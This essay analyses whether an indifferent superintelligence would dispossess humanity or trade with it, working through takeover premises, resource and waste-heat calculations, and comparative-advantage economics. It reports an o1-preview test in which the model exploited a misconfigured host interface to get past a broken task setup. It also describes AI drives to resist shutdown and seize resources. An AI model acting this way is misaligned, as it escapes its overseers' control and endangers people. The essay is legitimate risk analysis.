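# Would a superintelligent AI take humanity apart rather than trade with it? The economic argument and the dispute over molecular nanotechnology

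## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, including science and strategy. Researchers have argued for about two decades over what such a system would do with people if it were indifferent to them, meaning that its goals gave no weight, for or against, to human survival. Some expect it to leave humanity alone, or to trade with it as a rich country trades with a poor one. Others expect it to seize the land, energy and matter that humans hold, because it would gain more from using these itself than from anything humans could offer in exchange. The disagreement is partly about economics and partly about chemistry, since one proposed route to overwhelming power is molecular nanotechnology, a technology for building things atom by atom.

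The best-known statement of the pessimistic view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but that you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". This sentence follows a description of an AI that can already rearrange matter across the solar system, and readers who see it alone can easily miss that it assumes so much power. Yudkowsky reasoned that such an AI would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. It would reorganise matter to suit its goal, and people would survive only if that goal included some reason to keep them.

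Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI is indifferent to whether humans live or die.
2. Its goals can always use more resources, so extra matter or energy never becomes worthless to it.
3. It gains the power to take the resources that humans hold.
4. Taking those resources serves its goals better than leaving them in human hands and trading.
5. So the AI takes them, and humans lose what they live on.

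Yudkowsky's own numbered version, which the economist Bryan Caplan answered point by point in 2016, includes premise 4 in premise 2. Its example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. For that AI, leaving you alive means "an opportunity cost and a number of foregone paperclips". An opportunity cost is what an owner gives up by keeping a resource in its present use instead of putting it to its best other use. That cost alone doesn't settle what the AI would do, because it could be smaller than what people would pay to stay alive, or smaller than the cost of overpowering them. Premise 4 should therefore be stated separately.

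The premises call for quite different kinds of evidence. Premise 4 is economic. It depends on what an AI would gain from the matter, land and sunlight that humans use, whether comparative advantage (being able to make something while giving up less of other goods than a partner would) would make trade the better deal, and when the AI would lose less by taking than by bargaining. Premise 3 is mostly a question of chemistry and engineering. It depends on whether physics allows atom-by-atom manufacturing, how far experiments have come, how quickly a superintelligence could finish developing the technology, and whether ordinary robots and factories would serve it just as well. One objection to Premise 1 is that an AI might spare humans even at a small loss, for instance because it cares about them slightly. An objection to Premise 2 is that an AI might be content with little.

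### Why an AI could be indifferent

Premise 1 rests on the idea that intelligence does not determine an agent's goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is as useful for counting grains of sand as for curing disease. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Bostrom adds that even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who grasped them, an AI could lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be very powerful. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality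 Thesis*, argues that if an alien credibly offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, they would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many.

All of this establishes only a possibility. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses proponents of moving from that possibility to the much stronger claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. Caplan had a similar complaint. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or species is. He thought the argument needed the premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, which he accepted only because he expected governments to build such AIs on purpose.

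I think the complaint succeeds against anyone who treats orthogonality as a forecast. Bostrom notes that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and does not imply that it is easy in practice to give an AI any particular goal. Premise 1 is therefore best read as a supposition. How likely AI developers are to produce an indifferent superintelligence depends on how training shapes goals, which we cannot determine from arguments about what kinds of minds are possible.

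### Why many goals favour gathering resources

Premise 2 owes most to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) described a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. Unless its designers take special care, he argued, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviors in, because the robot can't play chess when it is off and plays better with more computing power. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, which help with almost any goal. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. He points out that people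 have no drive to fill out their tax returns, but do it because not doing it would get in the way of most other things they care about. He calls the idea instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones.

A motive to acquire resources doesn't determine how an AI would acquire them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's website, lists trade alongside manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get what others have. So premise 2 can explain why an AI would want human property, but the argument still needs premise 4 to explain why it wouldn't just buy it.

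Bostrom also attaches conditions that popular versions of the argument often omit. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology for acquiring and converting resources, or for one that competes with others of similar power. His strongest conclusions concern a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious rivals, so premise 2 depends on premise 3.

### Could an AI be content with little?

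One objection is that the AI might need no more than a few gigawatts and could leave Earth its sunlight, which is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky addressed this objection in 2024 in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

Yudkowsky's short answer is that developers would not stop at an AI that left people alone. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered no one, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen startups would carry on. These companies want AIs that can cure cancer and do novel engineering, and Yudkowsky thinks an AI able to solve problems that hard would also be tenacious.

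He gives the example of a security test of OpenAI's o1-preview model. The task was to break into a remote machine and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a bug kept the machine from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the host computer, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the string. This is decent evidence of persistence on an assigned task, but much weaker evidence for premise 2, which requires an AI that still has a use for more resources after it has done what its developers asked.

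Yudkowsky's longer answer is that contentment may not last, because an AI that aims only for a good-enough outcome can reach it by building an ambitious successor, much as a very lazy person might like to own hard-working genies. As stated, this shows only that the contented AI might build such a successor, since it has no more reason to do so than to do anything else that meets its standard.

Bostrom gives a stronger version, in which an AI wants exactly 32 paperclips and maximises the probability of having them. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. The benefit of checking shrinks quickly, but the AI continues as long as it has nothing better to do. Yudkowsky adds that training may leave an AI with a jumble of a hundred goals, in which case it would be content only if every one of them had a limit.

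Premise 2 doesn't hold for every possible mind. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which would have a reason to stay small. The reply about developers makes it plausible that somebody will build an ambitious superintelligence if many companies are trying, and one could be enough. That reply is weaker if developers learn to build systems that work very hard within limits, because customers pay for hard work on their own problems and have no use for an AI that hoards energy afterwards.

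### What it means to take humanity apart

Read literally, the line about atoms means that the AI would use human bodies as raw material. But people could also die because the AI uses the land and energy they depend on. For example, a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light, would freeze everyone on Earth unless its builder left a gap for sunlight to reach the planet. An AI could also kill people for reasons unrelated to what they own. It might do so to stop them from switching it off or building a rival superintelligence, or its industry might kill them as a side effect. Bostrom mentions both threats and bodies in a footnote, writing that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

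Rebutting one of these does not rebut the others. If human bodies contain only a trivial share of the available matter, an AI has much less reason to take people apart for it, but sunlight is still valuable. Even if space holds far more energy than Earth does, an AI that treats people as a danger would still be a threat to them. The technical demands also differ. Turning flesh into something useful takes advanced chemistry, while paving over farmland takes only a lot of construction.

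### Where molecular nanotechnology comes in

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology in which machines would build complex products by placing atoms or small molecules at chosen positions. The machines could also build copies of themselves from common elements, so a few of them could in theory grow into a large industry very fast.

Molecular nanotechnology matters to the argument because humans can bargain with a superintelligence only if trade with them is valuable or dispossessing them is difficult, and the technology would push both the value and the difficulty towards zero. An AI that commanded an industry built on it would no longer need people to run its power plants or make its chips, and could overpower human armies using few of its own resources.

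In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined an AI developing molecular nanotechnology in about a week, starting from proteins ordered from laboratories. But he also wrote of "other rapid infrastructure", meaning any way of acting on the physical world quickly and at scale. Premise 3 could therefore hold even if molecular nanotechnology were impossible, though the AI would need another route to the same power.

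### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who reject its conclusion, complain that the AI safety community has no single canonical text to argue with, but say this book comes closest.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares base premise 1 on machine learning. They argue that developers cannot specify the goals a superintelligence will pursue, so those goals are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human values. They support premise 3 with an analogy to chess. Anyone who plays against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can be confident of losing but cannot predict its moves, because predicting them would take equal skill. The rest repeats the 2008 argument that the AI would not care about humans but would want the resources they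 need.

The book tells one story of how humanity might lose, in which an AI releases a mild-seeming virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, so that people turn to the AI for cures. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares use the story as an illustration and do not predict those particular events. An online supplement addresses questions and objections chapter by chapter, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Introduction* that the book covers the entire core argument, so it should be possible to judge the argument on the book alone.

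The argument relies heavily on the comparison with chess, but superior play helps only if the position allows a win. Stockfish starts each game with as many pieces as its opponent, while an AI would start with no factories, mines or power stations of its own.

A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the central thesis remains unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is (giving an AI the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. This is a strong objection to a title as confident as the book's, since a conclusion that needs several uncertain steps cannot be more probable than the least probable of them.

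Yudkowsky's four claims aren't independent, so it would be a mistake to multiply their separate probabilities together. An AI capable enough to make premise 3 true would also find human labour easier to replace, which makes premise 4 more likely. One commenter on Caplan's post made this mistake by giving each claim even odds and arriving at about 6%.

Premise 4 is not among the review's three questions. Someone could grant that alignment fails and that the AI would win any fight, and still ask why it would start a fight if it would gain more from trade.

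## What would an AI gain from the matter, land and sunlight that humans use?

Premise 4, that taking serves the AI better than trading, depends partly on how much the AI would gain by taking. It would gain almost nothing from human bodies as raw material. The land and sunlight that people use would be valuable to an AI confined to Earth, but would add very little for one that could already collect most of the Sun's output.

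### Bodies as raw material

*Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 8 billion people weigh an average of 54 kg, or 430 billion kg in total. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kg, so humanity is roughly one part in 14 trillion of its mass. Even if an AI could convert all of the Earth's matter into energy, human bodies would supply only that fraction of the total.

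Humans are also a poor source of carbon, which an AI might want because living things concentrate it. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants hold 450 billion tonnes of this and humans hold 0.06 billion, so plants hold about 7,500 times as much.

The chemical energy in human bodies is just as modest. *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic* puts the fat and protein in a 66 kg man at about 144,000 kilocalories. That is 600 million joules, about as much energy as in 18 litres of petrol or the food a person eats in ten weeks. Scaled by weight to the whole population, the total is 3.9 × 10¹⁸ joules. Sunlight delivers about 173,000 terawatts (TW, or trillions of watts) to the Earth, so it supplies the same amount of energy in 23 seconds.

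Nate Soares has pointed out that this comparison doesn't settle the matter, because an AI can harvest both living things and the Sun, as long as living things yield more energy than it takes to collect them. This is correct, but each person would yield only as much energy as 18 litres of petrol, so even a small amount of energy spent catching and processing people would cancel the gain. Yudkowsky's line about atoms is therefore weakest when read literally.

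### Burning the biosphere

Soares also said that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day. He warned that he was recalling an old calculation he hadn't checked for years.

Published figures give a smaller ratio. Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015), in *Human domination of the biosphere*, convert living matter to energy at 35 billion joules per tonne of carbon. At that rate, the 550 billion tonnes in Bar-On and colleagues' census hold 1.9 × 10²² joules. Here is how that compares with a day of sunlight, which averages 340 watts per square metre over the whole planet, day and night, before clouds and air take their share:

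| | Living carbon (billion tonnes) | Energy per square metre (million joules) | Days of sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole globe | 550 | 38 | 1.3 |
| Land only | 470 | 111 | 3.8 |

Soares's figure of ten days of sunlight is about eight times too high for the globe and two to three times too high for land. The census is uncertain by a factor of 1.7 overall, which is too little to explain either gap. A square metre would need 8.4 kg of living carbon to reach ten days of sunlight, and land averages 3.2 kg, though a dense forest could hold enough.

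His broader point still holds after the correction. The biosphere stores about 30 years' worth of humanity's present energy use, which would be useful fuel for an AI whose industry was no bigger than ours, though it could be burned only once. Fossil fuels would be more convenient. Schramski and colleagues put the recoverable amount at up to 40 × 10²¹ joules, about twice the energy in the biosphere. Coal and oil are also far more concentrated than grass and leaves, so an AI that needed energy quickly would probably burn fossil fuels first.

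### Land

A human body uses about 100 watts, so everyone's metabolism together takes only 0.8 TW. But people use about 20 TW in fuels and electricity, and *How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium* estimates that they also appropriate about 30 TW of plant growth. According to Schramski and colleagues, humans have transformed about 83% of ice-free land, an area equal to roughly a fifth of the planet's surface.

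An AI could get much more energy from that land than people do. Spread over a fifth of the Earth, 30 TW of plant growth is about 0.3 watts per square metre. If half the sunlight reaches the ground and solar panels turn a fifth of that into electricity, they would produce 34 watts per square metre, more than a hundred times as much. Panels on all the land that humans have transformed would yield about 3,500 TW, or 170 times humanity's present energy use. This would kill people even if nobody attacked the farmers, because crops can't grow under the panels.

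However, the AI could also put its panels on the other four-fifths of Earth's surface, which is ocean, ice and land that people have barely touched. If it could build equally well there, taking the fifth that humans use would increase its area by only a quarter, or about four months of growth for an industry that doubles every year. Farmland would probably be worth more than this at first, because fields are easier to build on than ocean, and the AI would have few machines and want easy sites close to existing roads and power lines.

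### Waste heat

The Earth can also get rid of only so much heat. Nearly all the energy that an industry uses ends up as heat, which the planet must radiate into space, and it radiates more only by getting hotter. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for how much hotter. With their values for sunlight and for the share that Earth reflects, the planet absorbs 238 watts per square metre and has an average temperature of 288 K (15 °C). If industry adds Q watts per square metre, then

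warming = 288 × [(1 + Q ÷ 238)^(1/4) − 1].

At present Q is about 0.04, which causes a warming of about a hundredth of a degree. This is separate from the greenhouse effect, which is far larger today. But suppose that an AI's industry starts at humanity's present power use, doubles every year, and runs on nuclear energy or on power beamed down from space:

| Doublings | Power used (TW) | Heat added (watts per square metre) | Eventual warming (°C) |
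|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 10,500 | 21 | 6 |
| 10 | 21,000 | 41 | 12 |
| 12 | 84,000 | 165 | 41 |
| 13 | 168,000 | 330 | 70 |

Warming would endanger people well before waste heat matched absorbed sunlight, which happens between the twelfth and thirteenth doublings. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid warming of 6 °C could make global biodiversity collapse, and research on heat stress suggesting that 12 °C would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 °C the planet could start losing its water to space.

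The table shows the temperatures the Earth would eventually reach, though the oceans would delay the warming. But Balbi and Lingam think their formula gives an underestimate, because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would add to the warming. Such details have little effect on their conclusion, since if the planet could tolerate twice as much heat, an industry that doubles every year would gain only one more year. The growth rate matters much more. At the 2% a year typical since the Industrial Revolution, industry would take about 440 years to match absorbed sunlight.

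*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) describes a more extreme threshold, the "Kelvin limit", at which waste heat raises the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, that would take between 13 and 14 doublings of energy use. The paper argues that efficiency cannot prevent this. A more efficient AI would do more computing with each joule, but the joule would still end up as heat. An AI that always has a use for more energy would therefore reach the same limit with more computers.

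Solar panels on the ground cause less warming, because most of the light they absorb would have heated the Earth anyway. They add heat only by absorbing light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. Even if perfectly black panels covered the entire planet, the formula would give a warming of 27 °C. Those panels would leave no farmland, so people would starve before the heat killed them.

This is the clearest way an indifferent AI could kill everyone without meaning to. It would only have to keep building after a human engineer would stop. Machines need cooling too, but they can work at temperatures that would kill mammals, so the AI might have little reason of its own to stop at 6 °C. To keep the Earth habitable, it would have to move its growth into space at about the ninth doubling instead of the twelfth or thirteenth, which would be three or four years sooner if its industry doubled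 yearly.

### Sunlight

Once an AI can build in space, the Sun's energy is the largest resource it could gain. In MIRI's essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky calculated that the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun, less than half a billionth. An AI building a Dyson swarm would give up that fraction of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compared asking an AI to leave that gap to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault wouldn't send someone $77 just because he could easily afford it.

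The Earth moves, so a gap that stayed in one place would line up with it only briefly each year. To let sunlight reach the Earth all year, a fixed gap would have to be a ring that followed the whole of Earth's orbit. If the Sun were a single point of light, this ring would cover about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere around the Sun, almost 100,000 times as much as a gap that moved with the Earth. In the analogy, the price would rise from $77 to about $7 million.

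The gap would also have to be even larger because the Sun is much wider than the Earth. For a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, a gap that let the whole solar disc shine on Earth would cover about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere if it moved to follow the Earth, or about 0.7% if it were a fixed ring. Most of the light passing through would miss the Earth, but the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out, so the energy it had to give up could still be close to Yudkowsky's figure.

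The AI could keep a moving gap open for Earth's light without rearranging the whole swarm every day. Each collector could turn edge-on when it was about to block the light, and turn back afterwards. Collectors in ordinary orbits could not leave a fixed ring empty, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit. So sparing the Earth would take few resources if the AI planned for it, but the collectors would need continual steering, and an AI with no interest in the Earth would have no reason to arrange that.

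An AI that takes farmland has to send machines to where people live, and the people there may fight back. But it can take sunlight just by building in space, as it would if the Earth were empty.

### Does it matter that space is so big?

Some AI optimists argue that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because there is so much more matter and energy elsewhere. The Earth's share is indeed a tiny part of what an AI could eventually use. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, some 2 billion times what reaches the Earth.

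Yudkowsky replies that abundance elsewhere gives an AI no reason to give up what is nearby. If premise 2 holds and the AI can always use more, then it would rather have all of the sunlight than all but half a billionth of it. This refutes the view that the size of the solar system would protect us on its own. But in the analogy, Arnault already has the money, whereas the AI would first have to take the land and sunlight that people now have.

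Earth's resources would also be worth more to an AI than their total size suggests, because it would get them first. Its computers, mines and power stations would all start out on Earth. Going from humanity's present power use to the full output of the Sun takes about 44 doublings, and the first several would probably happen there. Anything that slowed those early doublings would delay all the later ones.

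How much a delay matters depends on the AI's goals. Suppose sparing humanity delayed the completion of a Dyson swarm by a year. The Sun will shine for roughly another 5 billion years, so a patient AI would lose about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sunlight it could collect, which is less than the share that falls on Earth. But an AI that valued everything 5% less for each year of delay would lose about 5% of its future's value, and an AI racing against a rival might lose everything. Soares adds that the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so even a patient AI would permanently lose some of them by starting later.

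The "space is big" objection is therefore weakest during the early period, when the Earth is most of what the AI has and a year may matter a great deal. It is stronger once the AI has a large industry in space, because taking the Earth would then add almost nothing. If humans use less than a billionth of what the AI could have, it would gain very little by dispossessing them, so a modest payment, a modest risk of resistance or even a slight concern for people might be enough for it to spare them. But if the AI has no such concern, and people can neither pay nor resist, even that small gain is a reason to take what they have.

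## Does comparative advantage mean that an AI would rather trade?

The usual economic objection to premise 4 is that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with someone who is worse. This is true when the alternative is leaving the other party alone. But an AI able to seize what humans have would compare trading with seizing, and would often gain more by seizing. Unless something else secured people's property, trade would protect them only while their work was worth more to the AI than the resources they hold.

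### What Ricardo proved

The economist David Ricardo published the result in 1817 to explain trade between countries. In his essay on sunlight for MIRI, Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns. Freedonia needs less labour than Sylvania for both:

| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

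Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, this takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Suppose Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns in exchange for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia then makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, which takes 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Both get the same food as before, but Freedonia works one hour less and Sylvania works five hours less.

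Both countries benefit from the trade because they give up different amounts of one food to make the other. In the time it takes to make a hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, but Sylvania could make only 1.5. So Sylvania has a comparative advantage in hot dogs, even though it is slower at making them. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both countries better off, and here the price is 2. The size of Freedonia's lead doesn't matter. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both foods, it would still save about 4% of its labour by trading.

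However, Freedonia would save only 4 hours even if it bargained so hard that Sylvania gained nothing. Now suppose that the scarce resource is kitchens, and that Freedonia has machines that could run Sylvania's kitchens as efficiently as its own. The trade saves Freedonia one hour of kitchen time, but if it took over Sylvania's kitchens, it would gain at least the 45 hours that Sylvania uses. Ricardo's theorem doesn't apply to that choice, because it assumes that each country keeps its own kitchens.

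### Trade or seizure?

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post written in reply to Yudkowsky, explains why it matters so much that both sides can refuse to trade. In Ricardo's model, a country that dislikes the terms can support itself instead, so a trade happens only if it leaves both sides at least as well off as they would be alone. The post also describes a model by an imaginary evil counterpart of Ricardo, in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders everyone there to make wine or cloth. He would still want to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted, because their alternative would be death instead of self-sufficiency.

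In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses a numerical example to show why an AI might be tempted to take our resources rather than trade. Suppose you need 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If you make a video and sell it to the AI for two hamburgers, you use half the energy you would have needed to make the hamburgers yourself. The AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules you used to make one.

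Armstrong concludes that if you could make a hundred videos a day, and the world would last only one day, the AI would try to take your energy even if its chance of success were one in fifty thousand. That figure seems too low. At the exchange rates in his example, a day of trade saves the AI 1,000 joules, and your energy supply is worth a million. If a failed attempt ended the trading, the AI would need at least a one in a thousand chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. That is still very small, and it would shrink further as the AI became more efficient.

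Rich countries trade with poor ones without conquering them, but this is weak evidence against Armstrong's view of what a superintelligence would do. He replies that hardly any country is better than another at everything, let alone by as much as a superintelligence would surpass humans. Most of a country's value is also in its people and infrastructure, and an invader would need time and effort to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. A superintelligence that could do all human work would have much less use for the people.

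The European conquest of the Americas is a closer parallel. Yudkowsky points out that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily more profitable to Europeans than their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* accepts this, but notes that Ricardo's model does imply that Europe could have become richer through peaceful trade, though it could have become richer still by taking the land. The post adds that conquerors sometimes take both the land and the labour, and that the conquered may die if the conquerors cannot command their labour.

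### What happened to the horses?

Even if nobody seizes anything, trade keeps a worker alive only if the work pays for the worker's upkeep. Yudkowsky's example is that Ricardo's law didn't stop people from sending horses to glue factories once they had cars.

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had fallen below 3 million by 1960, when farmers had more than 4.5 million tractors. Horse numbers fell even sooner in cities. The number of horses off farms dropped from 3.45 million in 1910 to about 380,000 in 1925.

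Horses could pull a plough as well as ever, but a mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, whether or not it worked. At the peak in 1915, American horses and mules took up 93 million acres of cropland. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and farmers could use the rest to grow food and fibre for people. By 1944, tractors were also saving farmers about 760 million hours a year of looking after animals.

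Horses and tractors worked side by side for decades. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this was partly because the spread of tractors changed the prices of horses and feed. Horses also kept a comparative advantage in some jobs, as Ricardo's theory would predict. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Csorba (1959) found that farmers still used them for light work such as planting, mostly on small farms. But two-thirds of the farms that used horses or mules in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days that year. A few days of planting could not pay for the upkeep of 26 million animals. Between 1948 and 1958, about 40% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms were slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

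The post on horses argues that the analogy misleads people about Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. Horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out, so the theory never applied to them and their fate does not show that it failed. Its author reread the post for a review of 2024's writing, still endorsed it, and still found the idea of humans trading with a superintelligence strange.

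A horse that owned itself and three acres of good cropland could have ignored the tractor and gone on eating. Real horses had no land, so they depended on owners who had better uses for it. Most people today are somewhere in between, because they own themselves but buy their food with wages. If their wages fell below the price of food, they would need savings, land or somebody's help. Owning themselves would not keep them fed if an AI took the land.

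### Would people trade with ants?

Another common reply to the hope of trade is that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks this reply misunderstands why we don't. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) lists many jobs that ants could do for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops and carrying glue into small cracks. We couldn't get this work by force, because all we could do is kill the ants and take their dirt and a few crumbs.

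Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, so she guesses that $5 would persuade them to work. She reckons that such a colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria every day, based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. She says we don't make this deal because we cannot tell ants what we want or make them understand that we would pay. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to us, so it would not face this obstacle.

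Grace's argument refutes the idea that the strong never have reason to deal with the weak, but it is less convincing as an account of what prevents trade. People communicate with horses and dogs well enough to put them to work, but give them only food and care in return, and decide how many to breed. And people would hire ants only until somebody built a cheaper machine for the same job. Grace concedes much of this, writing that at some point humans will be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us. She still argues that an AI could become very powerful before it can do everything that humans do, in which case people might remain useful for some niche tasks for a while.

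Even when two parties can talk, dealing with each other takes energy and time. In Armstrong's example, the AI saves 10 joules on each video, about as much energy as a ten-watt bulb uses in a second. If ordering the video, checking it and delivering the hamburgers took more than that, the AI would make its own. A system that thinks much faster than people might also leave machines idle while it waited for an answer. These overheads would rule out small jobs but matter less for large ones, because the AI could give a million people a year's work with a single set of instructions and do something else in the meantime.

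### Would limited computing power keep people in work?

The economist Noah Smith makes the best-known case that people would keep good jobs even if AI were better at all of them. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, starts with a venture capitalist who hires a secretary despite being a much faster typist himself, because typing would take time away from his deals. Smith argues that AI has a similar limit, since the world's computing power is limited at any moment and human brains don't use any of it.

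Smith gives an example in which a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor, five times the $200 a human doctor produces. But if the same computing power could produce $2,000 an hour as an electrical engineer, using it as a doctor would waste $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the medical work to the human. Smith adds that making AI abundant would not change this, because a richer society would find still more valuable things for it to do.

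This is a strong argument while computing power is hard to expand. But at $2,000 an hour, people would rush to build more of it. As they did, they would run out of engineering work worth $2,000 an hour and turn to less valuable work, including medicine. If the computing power in Smith's example eventually cost $50 an hour, a fifth of it could do the human doctor's work for $10, so nobody would have a reason to pay her more than that. She would still have a comparative advantage, but probably not a living wage. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the same point more generally. Comparative advantage implies that some human work will stay valuable, but it implies nothing about wages or the number of jobs.

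Smith is aware of the problem and replies that chips are very hard to make, citing a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. He also concedes that horses lost out to motor vehicles because both competed for the same scarce resources. He thinks city land and human attention mattered more than feed, though the 93 million acres of cropland suggest feed mattered a great deal on farms. With AI, he says, the shared resource is energy. If a lack of energy were the only obstacle to more computing power, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI.

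When Smith reposted the article in 2026, he stressed that he had only ever said good jobs were possible. He wrote that the real economic danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy", and called for some kind of limit on data centres. He expects governments to step in before people starve, and he assumes throughout that humans own the AI. Both assumptions are reasonable for the labour market of the next few years, but they fail for the superintelligence in premise 3, which is indifferent to humans, owns itself and can ignore governments.

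### What would human work earn?

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of work. He assumes that some finite amount of computing power can replicate any human job, and that the total supply of computing power grows without limit. Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, who discussed the paper on their podcast, suggest in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that it could be read as a formal version of the argument about trading with ants.

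His main result is a ceiling on pay. Let C be the computing power it takes to replicate a person's work, and A the value of what one more unit of computing power would produce. Then in the long run

wage ≤ A × C.

Nobody would pay a worker more than it costs to have a computer do the same job. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because a person who does the job frees computing power for something else. But it stops rising with the size of the economy, and the share of income that goes to workers shrinks towards zero as computing power grows.

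Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy must expand to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it need not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, and arts and crafts are probably supplementary. In the model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work to humans. Fortune (2026) reported this as the claim that most of what people do isn't important enough to bother replacing. This is less comforting than it sounds, because the economy leaves those jobs to humans when so many people are already available to do them that the jobs pay less than the ceiling.

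Restrepo also explains why the AI and humans would not simply specialise. If only people did some kind of bottleneck work, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and this would hold back the whole economy. His argument is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which doesn't require both sides to specialise. When one country is much larger than the other, the larger country makes both goods itself, and its own costs determine their prices.

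This has an awkward consequence for anyone hoping that an AI would value human trade. In the simplest version of Restrepo's model, where all work is a bottleneck,

total output = A × (computing power + the computing power that human work replaces).

The workers receive everything their work adds, and the owners of computing power receive the rest. So if an AI owned all the computers, its long-run income would be the same whether or not humans existed. It could gain from trade only by paying people less than the competitive wage.

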